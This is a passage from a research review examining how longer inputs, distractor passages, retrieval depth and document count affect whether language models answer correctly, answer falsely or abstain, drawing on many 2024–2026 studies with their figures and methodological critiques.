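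This is probably the most important difference between the tests, and it would explain why fabrication stayed at zero as the text grew. Sonnet 5's recall errors are consistent with this explanation, since recall questions have thousands of near-matches and the model sometimes answered them with a wrong value, though Eliav does not report whether those values belonged to other entities. Roig publishes a single fabrication rate for non-existent entities and missing details together, so the published RIKER results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation. Deleting some attributes from some of VeyraBench's entities and then asking for them would test it.

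### Later tests on patient records

Two tests from autumn 2026 use unanswerable questions about patient records, which are full of similar dates, drugs and measurements. Their texts are much shorter than the longest in VeyraBench, and neither test includes the newest frontier models.

For *ClinTraceBench*, Wang, Zhao and Zhao (2026) turned hospital records into 385 dialogues between patients and clinicians and wrote 1,500 questions that the records could not answer. Giving a model the full record instead of only the last visit increased false answers from about 1% to 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 7% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12% to 30% for DeepSeek V3.1 and from 10% to 30% for GPT-4o mini. This is a second test in which Haiku 4.5 gave answers that were not in the text.

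The models clearly gave more false answers here when they had more text, but they were also far more useful. They answered 12–16% of questions about laboratory values correctly with only the last visit, compared with 78–84% with the full record. They may have become more willing to answer in general with more to answer from.

The results without any record are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that Haiku then abstained on none of the unanswerable questions. But it also scored 1% on a set of four-option questions, where guessing would give about 25%. It was probably declining to answer, but in words that the scoring program did not recognise.

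Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, tested four open-weight models on patient histories averaging about 35,000 tokens. Of their 1,000 questions, 286 rested on a premise that the history did not support, and a model could pass these by rejecting the premise or abstaining. Models that did well on the answerable questions did not necessarily do well on these. The unsupported premises came from hospital admissions that almost fitted the question, so a model that searched the history would find something close to what the question described. VeyraBench's false premises were probably easier to check, because the text always gave the right value.

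## Longer input with the same information

Most of the tests so far made the text longer by adding facts as well as words. To find out whether length alone causes errors, researchers keep the needed facts the same and add text that doesn't help answer the question. In each of two detailed experiments from 2025, most models answered fewer questions correctly as the text grew. Neither experiment establishes that the added length caused more false statements, because a model that misses a fact may decline to answer.

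### One planted fact in a growing text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Hong, Troynikov and Huber wrote it for Chroma, a retrieval software company that Troynikov and Huber co-founded. Evidence that models handle long inputs badly helps Chroma's business, but the company published its code so that others could repeat the tests.

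The main test adapts a standard one called "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one fact (the needle) in a long unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The needle usually shares words with the question, so a model can find it by matching words. Hong and colleagues wrote two questions, one for a haystack of essays and one for a haystack of research papers. For each question they wrote 8 needles, some much less similar to the question than others. They tried 8 input lengths and 11 needle positions.

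In short texts, the stronger models found even the needles that least resembled the question. Performance fell as the haystack grew, and it fell faster for those needles. Difficult wording alone can't explain the decline, because the wording was the same at every length. All of these results come from two questions, so they are better evidence that a decline exists than of its typical size.

Models did better when Chroma shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. One would expect a stray fact to stand out more in a coherent essay, and Chroma has no explanation for the result.

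In another test, the models had to copy texts of up to 10,000 words, each made of one repeated word with a single different word inserted. At around 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B began writing about needing a break and maybe going to the beach. The reply gets longer as the prompt does, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of input length. Few readers would also mistake such a reply for an answer.

### Which models abstained and which answered wrongly

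Chroma also added distractors, which are near-matches to the needle. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle was the advice to write every week. The four distractors were advice from a professor, the classmate's worst advice, advice from a high-school classmate, and advice that the narrator no longer believed in. One distractor lowered performance, and four lowered it further. With the number of distractors fixed, the damage grew as more unrelated text was added, which bears on whether length or near-matches cause fabrication, a question RIKER left open.

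With four distractors present, the models failed in different ways. Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to state that they could find no answer. GPT models had the highest rates and often gave confident wrong answers. The needle was always in the text, so both kinds of reply were errors, but only the confident wrong answers were hallucinations. Chroma reports this breakdown only for the four-distractor condition, so its results don't show how often models assert something false when the added text is merely irrelevant.

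The same difference appeared in a more realistic test, with 306 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant. Each model answered once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they declined to answer when given the full history. When asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from planting tomatoes, Sonnet 4 wrongly replied that the history did not give the dates. The full histories sometimes contained distractors, so length may not account for the whole gap.

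### Padding with blank and masked text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule out distraction. They split each short problem into evidence and a question, and put padding between the two. The problems were sums of three variables from a list of fifty, school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (HumanEval).

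The first experiment used essays as padding. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited the evidence and question perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy was 24.2 points lower than on the short versions. The model recited and answered in separate runs, so the recitation shows that it could find the evidence, but not that it did so while answering.

Next they replaced the essays with blank spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama and Mistral 7B still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 points on the sums. When they moved the evidence next to the question, with all the spaces before both, Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17.

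Finally, they masked the padding, so that the models could use only the evidence and the question but treated them as 30,000 tokens apart. These are the accuracies without padding and with the masked padding:

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of variables | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
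| Programming | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Masked tokens can hurt performance more than visible padding. On the programming tasks, Llama lost 50 points with masked tokens and 19.4 with visible spaces. Some of the larger loss may come from the masked gap of 30,000 tokens, which is probably unlike anything in Llama's training.

Blank spaces affected larger closed models much less. At 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics, 1 on multiple choice and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The results for Claude are hard to use. Two of its four tasks have identical figures throughout, which looks like a copying mistake. Its multiple-choice score fell to about 15%, below the 25% that guessing would give, so many of its replies probably didn't choose an option.

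Du and colleagues count only correct answers, so their figures don't separate false statements from abstentions. In the failure they use as an illustration, the model abstained. After 25,000 spaces, it worked out that a variable equalled 100, then said that it did not have the variable's value and could not answer. A wrong sum is a false statement, but faulty code usually isn't, so Llama's 50-point drop on programming should not be read as a 50-point rise in hallucination.

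Newer models still fail on some problems when every fact they need is in the text. In *GraphNIAH*, Tran and Saparov (2026) asked models whether a chain of citations in the text connected two papers, and accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. With chains of 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing on yes-or-no questions, mostly because they answered "no". When a chain did exist, that "no" was a hallucination, probably caused by an incomplete search. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) compares the effects of proof depth and context length. At the same depth, models did worse with a longer context, and the effect was about as large as that of depth.

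### Reciting the evidence first

As a remedy, Du and colleagues had the model copy out the relevant evidence, then answer from that copy in a new prompt without the long text. With about 26,000 tokens of essay padding, this raised Mistral's score on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score with no padding from 70.6% to 76.2%, so the shorter input probably doesn't explain the whole gain. GPT-4o's score on the harder of two sets of questions about documents rose by 4 points at 32,000 tokens and about 2 at 128,000.

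The remedy depends on an accurate copy. Du and colleagues acknowledge that when open models failed to retrieve the evidence from realistic documents, the method did worse than answering directly. The remedy also depends on leaving the original text out of the second prompt. Reasoning models already copy a great deal while the long text is still in the prompt. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured the share of three-word sequences in their reasoning that came straight from the prompt. For Qwen-3.5-Plus, it rose from 41.5% at 8,000 tokens to 70.8% at 64,000, and the paper treats this copying as a fault that training should correct.

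### Facts in the middle

In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues reported that models of the GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generation used a fact less well when it was in the middle of the context than near either end. For simple lookups, the effect had largely disappeared from newer models by 2025. Chroma found no notable difference between its 11 needle positions, and *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash found planted facts anywhere in a nearly full context.

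Some harder tests from 2026 still show the pattern. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy on tasks about words and paragraphs was lowest in the middle, but most models did best there when they had to fill in a missing sentence. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) moved a whole mathematics problem instead of a fact. When 64,000 tokens of solved problems surrounded the target problem, MiMo-v2-Flash got 96% right with the target last and 8% with it in the middle. Of four newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 differed by 4 points or less between the two positions, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro lost 32 points. When the surrounding problems were unsolved, all four lost between 16 and 56 points.

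In many of these errors, the model gave a false answer instead of abstaining. When the problem was in the middle of the input, 76% of the five older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Those models were apparently solving the wrong problem. Adding unrelated prose barely reduced accuracy for most of them. Zhang and colleagues concede that the other problems may act as distractors, so this is weak evidence that position alone causes hallucination.

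Researchers disagree about what causes the weakness. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the models' architecture and finds that it grew over the first 100 training steps of a small model. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a different paper from the 2023 original, attributes it to training tasks that reward recalling both early and recent text. The architecture may well produce the weakness at first, but training can reduce it. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) shows that it shrank in Hunyuan-A13B as the model trained on more long text.

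### Why length might do harm

One proposed mechanism is that attention spreads over more tokens. To choose its next token, a model scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token matters and *N* others each score lower by Δ. The weight on the token that matters is then

*w* = 1 / (1 + *N*e<sup>−Δ</sup>).

If Δ is 7, the weight on the right token is about 0.52 with 1,000 other tokens and about 0.01 with 100,000. The right token still gets more weight than any other single token, but with 100,000 others, they together get almost all of the weight.

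Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured this in a small model that they trained to name the document relevant to a query. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, the right document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, and the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. Making the scores sharper as the collection grew brought accuracy back above 16%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built on the same base. This is good evidence that diluted attention caused much of the failure. But the added documents included many near-matches, and the model had trained with only 256 documents at a time.

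*The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why filtering out distractors often helps less than expected. In its experiments, filtering helped mainly by shortening the context, unless it removed nearly all the distractors.

Diluted attention can't explain the losses with masked padding, because masked tokens receive no weight. Du and colleagues point instead to a shortage of long distances between tokens in training. Even in a training text of 2,048 tokens, only one pair of tokens is 2,047 apart, while 2,047 pairs are neighbours. Short documents make the imbalance worse. An, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, found that distances of 1,536 or more made up less than 5% of those in a common training collection cut to 2,048 tokens. They trained two small models with different maximum lengths,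 and both could use a given distance once it had appeared about the same number of times in their training. They also altered existing models, without retraining, to treat long distances as shorter ones that were more common in training. This raised scores on a test of finding several planted facts by an average of 18 points across seven models.

Unfamiliar distances between the evidence and the question can't explain every loss of accuracy either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the evidence, accuracy still fell, even though the evidence was right beside the question. Diluted attention could explain this, since the spaces were visible to the model. The two padding arrangements therefore suggest at least two mechanisms, though neither predicts whether a model that misses a fact will abstain or assert something false.

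### Less checking and more confidence

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) provides the most direct link between irrelevant text and confident error. The study put passages of Shakespeare before difficult mathematics and science questions. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 66% less reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash wrote 16% less and lost no accuracy. In a closer study of Qwen3-32B, most of the lost reasoning came after the model's first candidate answer, when it would otherwise have checked its work.

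Rodionov and colleagues then took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written without any added text and asked the model to rate its confidence in that reasoning. It gave the highest rating to 62% of these pieces of reasoning when the context contained no irrelevant text, and to 90% when it contained 16,000 tokens of it. The reasoning was identical, so its quality cannot explain the increase. Higher confidence in the same reasoning gives a model less reason to abstain, but the experiment did not test whether the model abstained less often.

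Further training restored the checking more easily than the accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text added. Putting 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare before a problem then barely changed the length of the model's reasoning, but it still lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%.

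## More retrieved passages and more documents to summarise

A search system picks passages because they resemble the question, unlike blank spaces or passages of Shakespeare, which have nothing to do with it. Each added passage may contain the answer, but one that doesn't is usually a distractor, so retrieving more can help or harm.

Jiang, Ma and Chen (2024), in *LongRAG*, measured recall, the share of questions whose answer appears in the retrieved text. They searched 22 million short Wikipedia passages for answers to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The top passage contained the answer for 52.2% of questions, the top 100 for 89.9%, and the top 200 for 91.3%.

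If a model can answer only from the retrieved text, its accuracy with *k* passages is

accuracy(*k*) = recall(*k*) × use(*k*),

where use(*k*) is the share of questions it gets right when the answer is among the passages. Going from 1 passage to 100 multiplies recall by 1.72, so accuracy rises unless use falls by more than 42%. Going from 100 to 200 multiplies recall by only 1.015, so a 1.5% fall in use cancels the gain. Once recall levels off, even slightly harmful distractors will bring accuracy down.

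### Accuracy rises and then falls

In October 2024, Jin, Yoon and colleagues reported this pattern in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*. They tested Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro on Natural Questions, varying the number of retrieved passages and the search system. One system, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and the other, e5, compares learned representations of meaning. As passages were added, accuracy with e5 rose at first and then fell sharply or levelled off, while accuracy with BM25 generally kept rising or slipped a little.

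e5 is the better system by the usual measure, since its top 40 passages contained the answer for 90% of the questions, against 73% for BM25. This may partly explain the earlier fall, because e5 has less recall to gain from further passages. But its distractors are also more harmful, because when a strong search system returns a passage without the answer, that passage tends to look a lot like one that has it. Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number without it, chosen by e5, BM25, a third search system or at random. Accuracy generally fell as the distractors accumulated, and those from e5 did more harm than those from BM25 or random ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with hard negatives.

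Jin and colleagues put the highest-ranked passages at the beginning and end of the context and the lowest-ranked in the middle, where models of that generation made least use of text. This reordering made almost no difference with a few passages, but it consistently improved accuracy with many.

Where the peak falls depends on how much text comes with each search result. Jiang and colleagues compared short passages with whole Wikipedia documents and with groups of linked documents:

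| Unit | Number retrieved | Recall | Accuracy starts to fall between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 1 / 100 / 200 | 52.2% / 89.9% / 91.3% | 100 and 200 |
| Document | 1 / 5 / 10 | 69.5% / 85.4% / 88.1% | 5 and 10 |
| Group of documents | 1 / 4 / 8 | 71.7% / 86.3% / 88.5% | 4 and 8 |

The best amount of text was around 30,000 tokens for all three units. The longer units gave better answers, even though their recall was no higher than that of 100 or 200 passages. On a set of questions about scientific papers, answers based on one whole paper of about 5,000 tokens scored 26.3 for word overlap with the reference answers, while answers based on 100 passages of 200 tokens each scored 22.6. Retrieving ten whole papers lowered the score to 21.6. *LongRAG* is therefore good evidence for giving the model more of the text around each search result, but not for giving it more results.

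Repeat experiments from 2026 differ on whether accuracy eventually falls as more passages are added. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), results peaked at three passages in one specialist field and five in another. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. Gemini 3 Flash got 38% right with 4 passages and 70% with 200, and its accuracy had not begun to fall.

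The questions probably explain much of that difference. With 10 passages, the search found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%, so there was still much room to improve recall. The result doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash ignores distractors. Banerjee and colleagues also used only 50 questions, so each one accounts for two percentage points.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

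None of these results separates false answers from abstentions, but *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) does so in a small experiment with ten trials per condition. GPT-4o had to retrieve one fact hidden among sentences that included decoys. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew, and a manual check of the errors found that the model had hallucinated by giving the decoys' values rather than abstaining.

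Models given too few passages may abstain unnecessarily. In a second test, Banerjee and colleagues asked models about one of eleven scientific papers and let them reply that a question was unanswerable. Models that saw only retrieved extracts declined 24–40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13–18% when they had all eleven papers. Adding passages could therefore turn some abstentions into correct answers and others into false ones, as Wang and colleagues found when they gave models full patient records. Reporting only accuracy would show the gain in correct answers but not the increase in false ones.

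### The number of documents and their resemblance to the answer

Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025), in *More Documents, Same Length*, varied the number of documents while keeping the total context length the same. Each question originally came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which held the necessary facts. They removed some or all of the distractor paragraphs and lengthened the remaining paragraphs with neighbouring text from the same articles, keeping the facts in similar positions.

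Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 generally scored 5–10% better with fewer documents, while Qwen2 scored about the same regardless of the number. The effect was weaker in the smaller version of each model. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answer, so they don't show whether the models gave more false answers.

Levy and colleagues conclude that handling many documents is a separate difficulty from handling long text. Another explanation is that the replacement text was less misleading. The original distractors came from a search for text related to the question, while the replacement text was whatever came before or after a paragraph. Removing documents may therefore have removed near-matches too. This explanation also fits the finding that the larger models did better with more documents when the distractors were random Wikipedia paragraphs. If adding random documents helps, the number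 of documents can't be harmful in itself.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested resemblance more directly. They gave two very small models 20 snippets of 50 words, one of which contained the answer. In one version, BM25 had ranked the other 19 highly for the question. In the other, the researchers replaced 15 of those 19 with snippets that BM25 had ranked far lower. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference:

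| Model | Answer snippet alone | With 19 close distractors | With 4 close and 15 weaker distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 52.5 | 24.5 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5 | 22.0 | 26.5 |

With weaker distractors, Phi-2 regained only 6 of the 28 points it had lost. Qwen regained 4.5 points, which could be chance, although the share of its replies that contained the correct answer anywhere rose more clearly, by 9 points. When the snippets were 80 words long, Qwen's exact-match score did not recover at all. Resemblance therefore accounts for some of the damage here, but most of the damage remained. The four close distractors that stayed in could cause much of the rest, as could the extra text. Models this small may also struggle with 20 snippets of any kind.

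### Whether random documents help

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that irrelevant documents can help. It reported that adding random documents raised accuracy by up to about 35%. The effect was strongest when the passage with the answer came last, next to the question.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the original results and traced most of the benefit to the test's instructions. The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens, the software cut off every reply at 15 tokens, and the models received plain text instead of the chat format that some had trained on. Many replies ended before reaching the answer, and in other cases the models declined to answer even though the answer was in the text they were given. These failures were more common with no random documents, so adding random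 documents appeared to help.

Mazuryk and colleagues then used the chat format, allowed 100 tokens, and removed both the five-token limit and the invitation to decline. Here are the accuracies without random documents and with 14 of them:

| Model | Original instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.9% → 61.0% | 81.3% → 78.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.6% → 67.9% | 87.0% → 85.1% |
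| Mistral 7B | 75.9% → 72.4% | 85.7% → 84.4% |
| Falcon3 7B | 71.3% → 68.6% | 85.7% → 83.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.6% → 52.3% | 87.1% → 86.8% |

Llama 3's apparent gain of 53 points came mostly from replies that contained only blanks and a fragment of the instructions. With the revised instructions, random documents reduced accuracy for all five models. The losses were small, which agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that random passages do less harm than retrieved ones.

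Another version of the prompt asked for short answers and told the models to reply "Unsure about answer" if unsure. All five models scored lower with it. Qwen2.5's accuracy with only the answer passage was 76.1%, 11 points lower than without that instruction. The models probably abstained on some questions they could have answered correctly, but Mazuryk and colleagues measured only accuracy.

The instructions don't explain why random documents helped the larger models that Levy and colleagues tested. The test kept the length fixed, so each random paragraph replaced text from other articles, including those with the answer. The random text may have helped because the text it replaced was more confusing.

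### Attempts to measure hallucination directly

*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) reports hallucination rates for K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a context window of 1 million tokens. The experiment varied the number of documents from 5 to 100 and the share of irrelevant ones from 0 to 75%. On questions that require facts from two Wikipedia articles, the hallucination rate was 12.3% with the full documents and 10.3% with extracts chosen by a search system. In conversations based on several documents, the rate ranged from about 20% to 33% and had no consistent relation to the share of irrelevant text.

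This is weak evidence that irrelevant documents make little difference. The study spread about 7,160 replies over 120 combinations of settings, or roughly 60 replies each, so noise could easily hide a modest effect. The two-point gap between full documents and extracts is also too small to mean much by itself.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, appear to offer much stronger evidence of harm. They tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, first with no added text and then with one more snippet in each of 15 rounds. In one series, the snippets were relevant but partly flawed. They describe the snippets in the other series as deliberately misleading in one part of the paper and as factual but unrelated in another. They report that hallucination rose steadily until it levelled off.

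The paper's own figures don't show a steady rise. In the series with relevant snippets, the hallucination rate was already 78–90% after one snippet and was 90–92% after fifteen. Falcon3-7B's rate rose from 82% to 98%, then fell to 90%. In the other series, the rates started at 88–96% and reached 100% by the fifth round. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each was measured on about 50 questions, so many of the changes amount to one or two answers.

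The hallucination test was also very strict. It flagged any reply that failed one of three checks, and one check failed every reply containing a name or number missing from the reference answers, even if that name or number was correct. More seriously, from the seventh round on, all six models had the same average similarity to the reference answers to four decimal places, which should not happen with different models. The program may have scored the snippets along with the reply, which would explain the match because every model received the same snippets. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is poor evidence about how hallucination grows with added text.

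Even a sound version of this experiment would show only how flawed snippets affect a model. A model that repeats false statements from those snippets may be following its source faithfully. To test whether volume matters, the researchers would also have needed a series of accurate snippets.

### More documents to summarise

A summary has no single correct answer, so a model can leave out facts without saying anything false. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models to list the information about a given topic in sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents. The documents were artificial news articles and conversations, averaging about 750 words. They were written around known facts, so a judging model could compare each bullet point in a summary with the facts the summary should have contained.

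Increasing the number of documents from 2 to 10 changed the share of hallucinated bullet points by no more than about 5% for most models, and raised it by up to 10% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The share of relevant facts that reached the summary fell much more, so the extra source material mainly caused omissions.

Hallucination rates reached 45% for news and 75% for conversations. But Belem and colleagues counted any bullet point that matched none of the expected facts as a hallucination, even if it was a true statement about another topic. When they checked more than 700 bullet points by hand, most of the errors were off-topic, repetitive or too general to be useful. For news summaries of two documents, only 11–36% of the errors, depending on the model, misrepresented a detail, and 0–9% were invented. About 12 of GPT-4o's 55 errors in that check misrepresented a detail, and none was invented.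 The documents therefore support most of what the study calls hallucination.

Belem and colleagues also asked models to summarise topics that the documents never discussed, and told them to reply "No insights found" if nothing was relevant. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases, and GPT-4o in up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B was the most reliable, declining 71% of the time on news. The models generally became much less likely to decline as the number of documents grew, especially when the documents were conversations, though Llama's rate of declining fell by less than 8%.

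This is some of the clearest evidence that more source material makes models less likely to abstain when they should. The missing topics were related to the documents' general theme, so each added document probably supplied more material close to the requested topic. Because off-topic statements were common in the manual check, many of the summaries may have contained real facts about something else. A reader who asked about a product's reliability might notice if the summary listed facts about its price, but could easily mistake facts closer to the topic for an answer.

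### Longer summaries

People often ask for longer summaries of longer sources, so the effect of a long source is easy to confuse with that of a long output. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) varied both in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*. They had four models summarise texts of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, either in 100–200 words or at a length that grew with the source, up to 2,000 words for the longest. A program then split each summary into simple factual claims and scored how well the source supported them.

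The last part of a summary was usually the least faithful. In short summaries, faithfulness declined about as much for sources of 1,000 tokens as for sources of 8,000. The decline was steeper in long summaries. When GPT-4o mini summarised the same 6,000-token text in 50, 200 and 800 words, the 800-word summary lost much of its faithfulness towards the end. Mistral 7B was an exception, as the end of its long summaries was sometimes at least as faithful as the beginning.

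These are the scores for each fifth of Llama 3.1 8B's long summaries, where 1 means full support:

| Source length | Summary length | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 200–250 words | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1,600–2,000 words | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

The average falls only from 0.72 to 0.70, although both the source and the summary are about eight times as long, so the proportion of unsupported material barely changes. But at a similar rate of error, a summary eight times as long contains roughly eight times as many errors, an increase that a percentage doesn't show.

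On a set of news articles, human-written summaries became less faithful in the middle and then recovered, so summaries don't inevitably get worse towards the end. Yang and colleagues suggest that models increasingly attend to what they have already written instead of to the source. Most of the models shifted their attention this way as the output grew, but Mistral did not. This is only a correlation across four models.

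The scoring may exaggerate the decline. It compares each claim with one piece of the source at a time, so a closing sentence that correctly combines several points could receive a low score. Belem and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini often ended their summaries with such general conclusions. Using a different scoring method, they also found that later bullet points were less accurate, so the decline is probably not just an artefact of the scoring.

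Summarising a text in sections and then merging the results reduced the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75, while the first fifth barely changed. Each step has a shorter source and a shorter output, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. Belem and colleagues kept only the first five bullet points, which improved the balance between including relevant facts and leaving out errors by at most 2.5 points.

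A longer answer from one model can still be more reliable than a shorter answer from another. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about European data protection law. GPT-5 with BM25 made the most claims per answer, 17.9 on average, yet had the lowest share of answers with a hallucination, 20.1%. Llama 3 8B with e5 had the highest share, 48.3%.

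## When the supplied text does not contain the answer

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one of them contains the answer, but for many questions none does. Models given documents tend to abstain less often than models answering from memory, and some of the additional answers are false. It is harder to tell how many are false than it appears from the best-known figures, because a model should abstain less when the passages contain the answer.

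### What counts as enough

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call the supplied text, or context, sufficient if the information in it supports a plausible answer to the question. Suppose the question is where Bob was born. A text stating that Bob's mother was born in New York is relevant but insufficient. It becomes sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A text is also insufficient if it leaves an ambiguity unresolved. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille resolves the ambiguity.

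A program can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it can label a context before the model replies. Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro instructions and one worked example, and its labels matched human labels for 93% of 115 difficult question-context pairs. Labels based on searching the context for the known correct answer matched for 81%.

Under this definition, a text that gives a false answer still counts as sufficient, which matters for web search. Joren and colleagues accept this because the rater has no list of true answers to check against.

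They used the rater on three sets of questions. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, along with web pages that people chose to support the answers. Most questions in Musique and HotpotQA require combining facts from several passages. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only about 45% of those in Musique. Allowing 6,000 tokens of text instead of 2,000 raised these shares modestly, and allowing 10,000 made almost no further difference.

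### Abstention with and without documents

Models answered more questions correctly with documents, but they also abstained less often:

| Model | Abstentions without documents | Abstentions with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

The totals don't establish a loss of the ability to abstain when appropriate, which is how Joren and colleagues interpret them. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where most contexts were sufficient. A model that answered every question with sufficient context and no others would have abstained on 22.6% of the questions. If Gemini's 18.6% comes from the same test, its abstention rate was only 4 points lower than that, though it may have abstained on the wrong questions.

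The paper doesn't name the test behind the other two models' figures, and it is unclear which test Claude's come from. Claude's reported accuracies on FreshQA work out to about 64% overall, which adds up to more than 100% when combined with the 52% abstention rate. The figures either come from different tests or use different denominators.

The results on the 115 pairs with human labels are more informative, because they show what models did when the text fell short. The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind:

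| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5 | 19.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

All five models abstained more often than they answered wrongly when the context was insufficient, although the paper's general conclusion is that models hallucinate more than they abstain in this situation. Claude still answered more than a third of these questions wrongly, but made almost no errors when the context was sufficient. Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient context, so each reply accounts for about 2 percentage points.

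That table has no closed-book results to compare with, but two of the paper's authors give some elsewhere. In *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, a post for Google Research, Rashtchian and Juan (2025) report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and to 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The increase probably overstates the harm from the documents because, in the paper's breakdowns, the closed-book rate covers all the questions, while the other covers only those that the documents were insufficient to answer, which are likely to be harder. Even so, a gap of 56 points is difficult to attribute to harder questions alone, since Gemma could have abstained on those too.

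Retrieval had the opposite effect on Mistral 7B, reducing its wrong answers. On Musique, they fell from 63.6% to 59.4% even though abstentions fell from 29.8% to 11.8%, because the model got many more questions right. On HotpotQA, they fell from 60.4% to 44.2%, and abstentions rose slightly. Mistral often guessed without documents, so retrieval had few abstentions to turn into wrong answers. Retrieval seems most likely to add false answers when a model often abstains without documents, as Gemma apparently did.

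### Deciding when to answer

The leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions for which the rater found the context insufficient, so a system that always abstained on such questions would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues think most of these answers came from memory. Others were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, or drew on text that supplied only part of what the model needed. One question asked which role the star of *Claudine's Return* had played in a television comedy. The text named the actress but not the role, which the model had to supply from memory.

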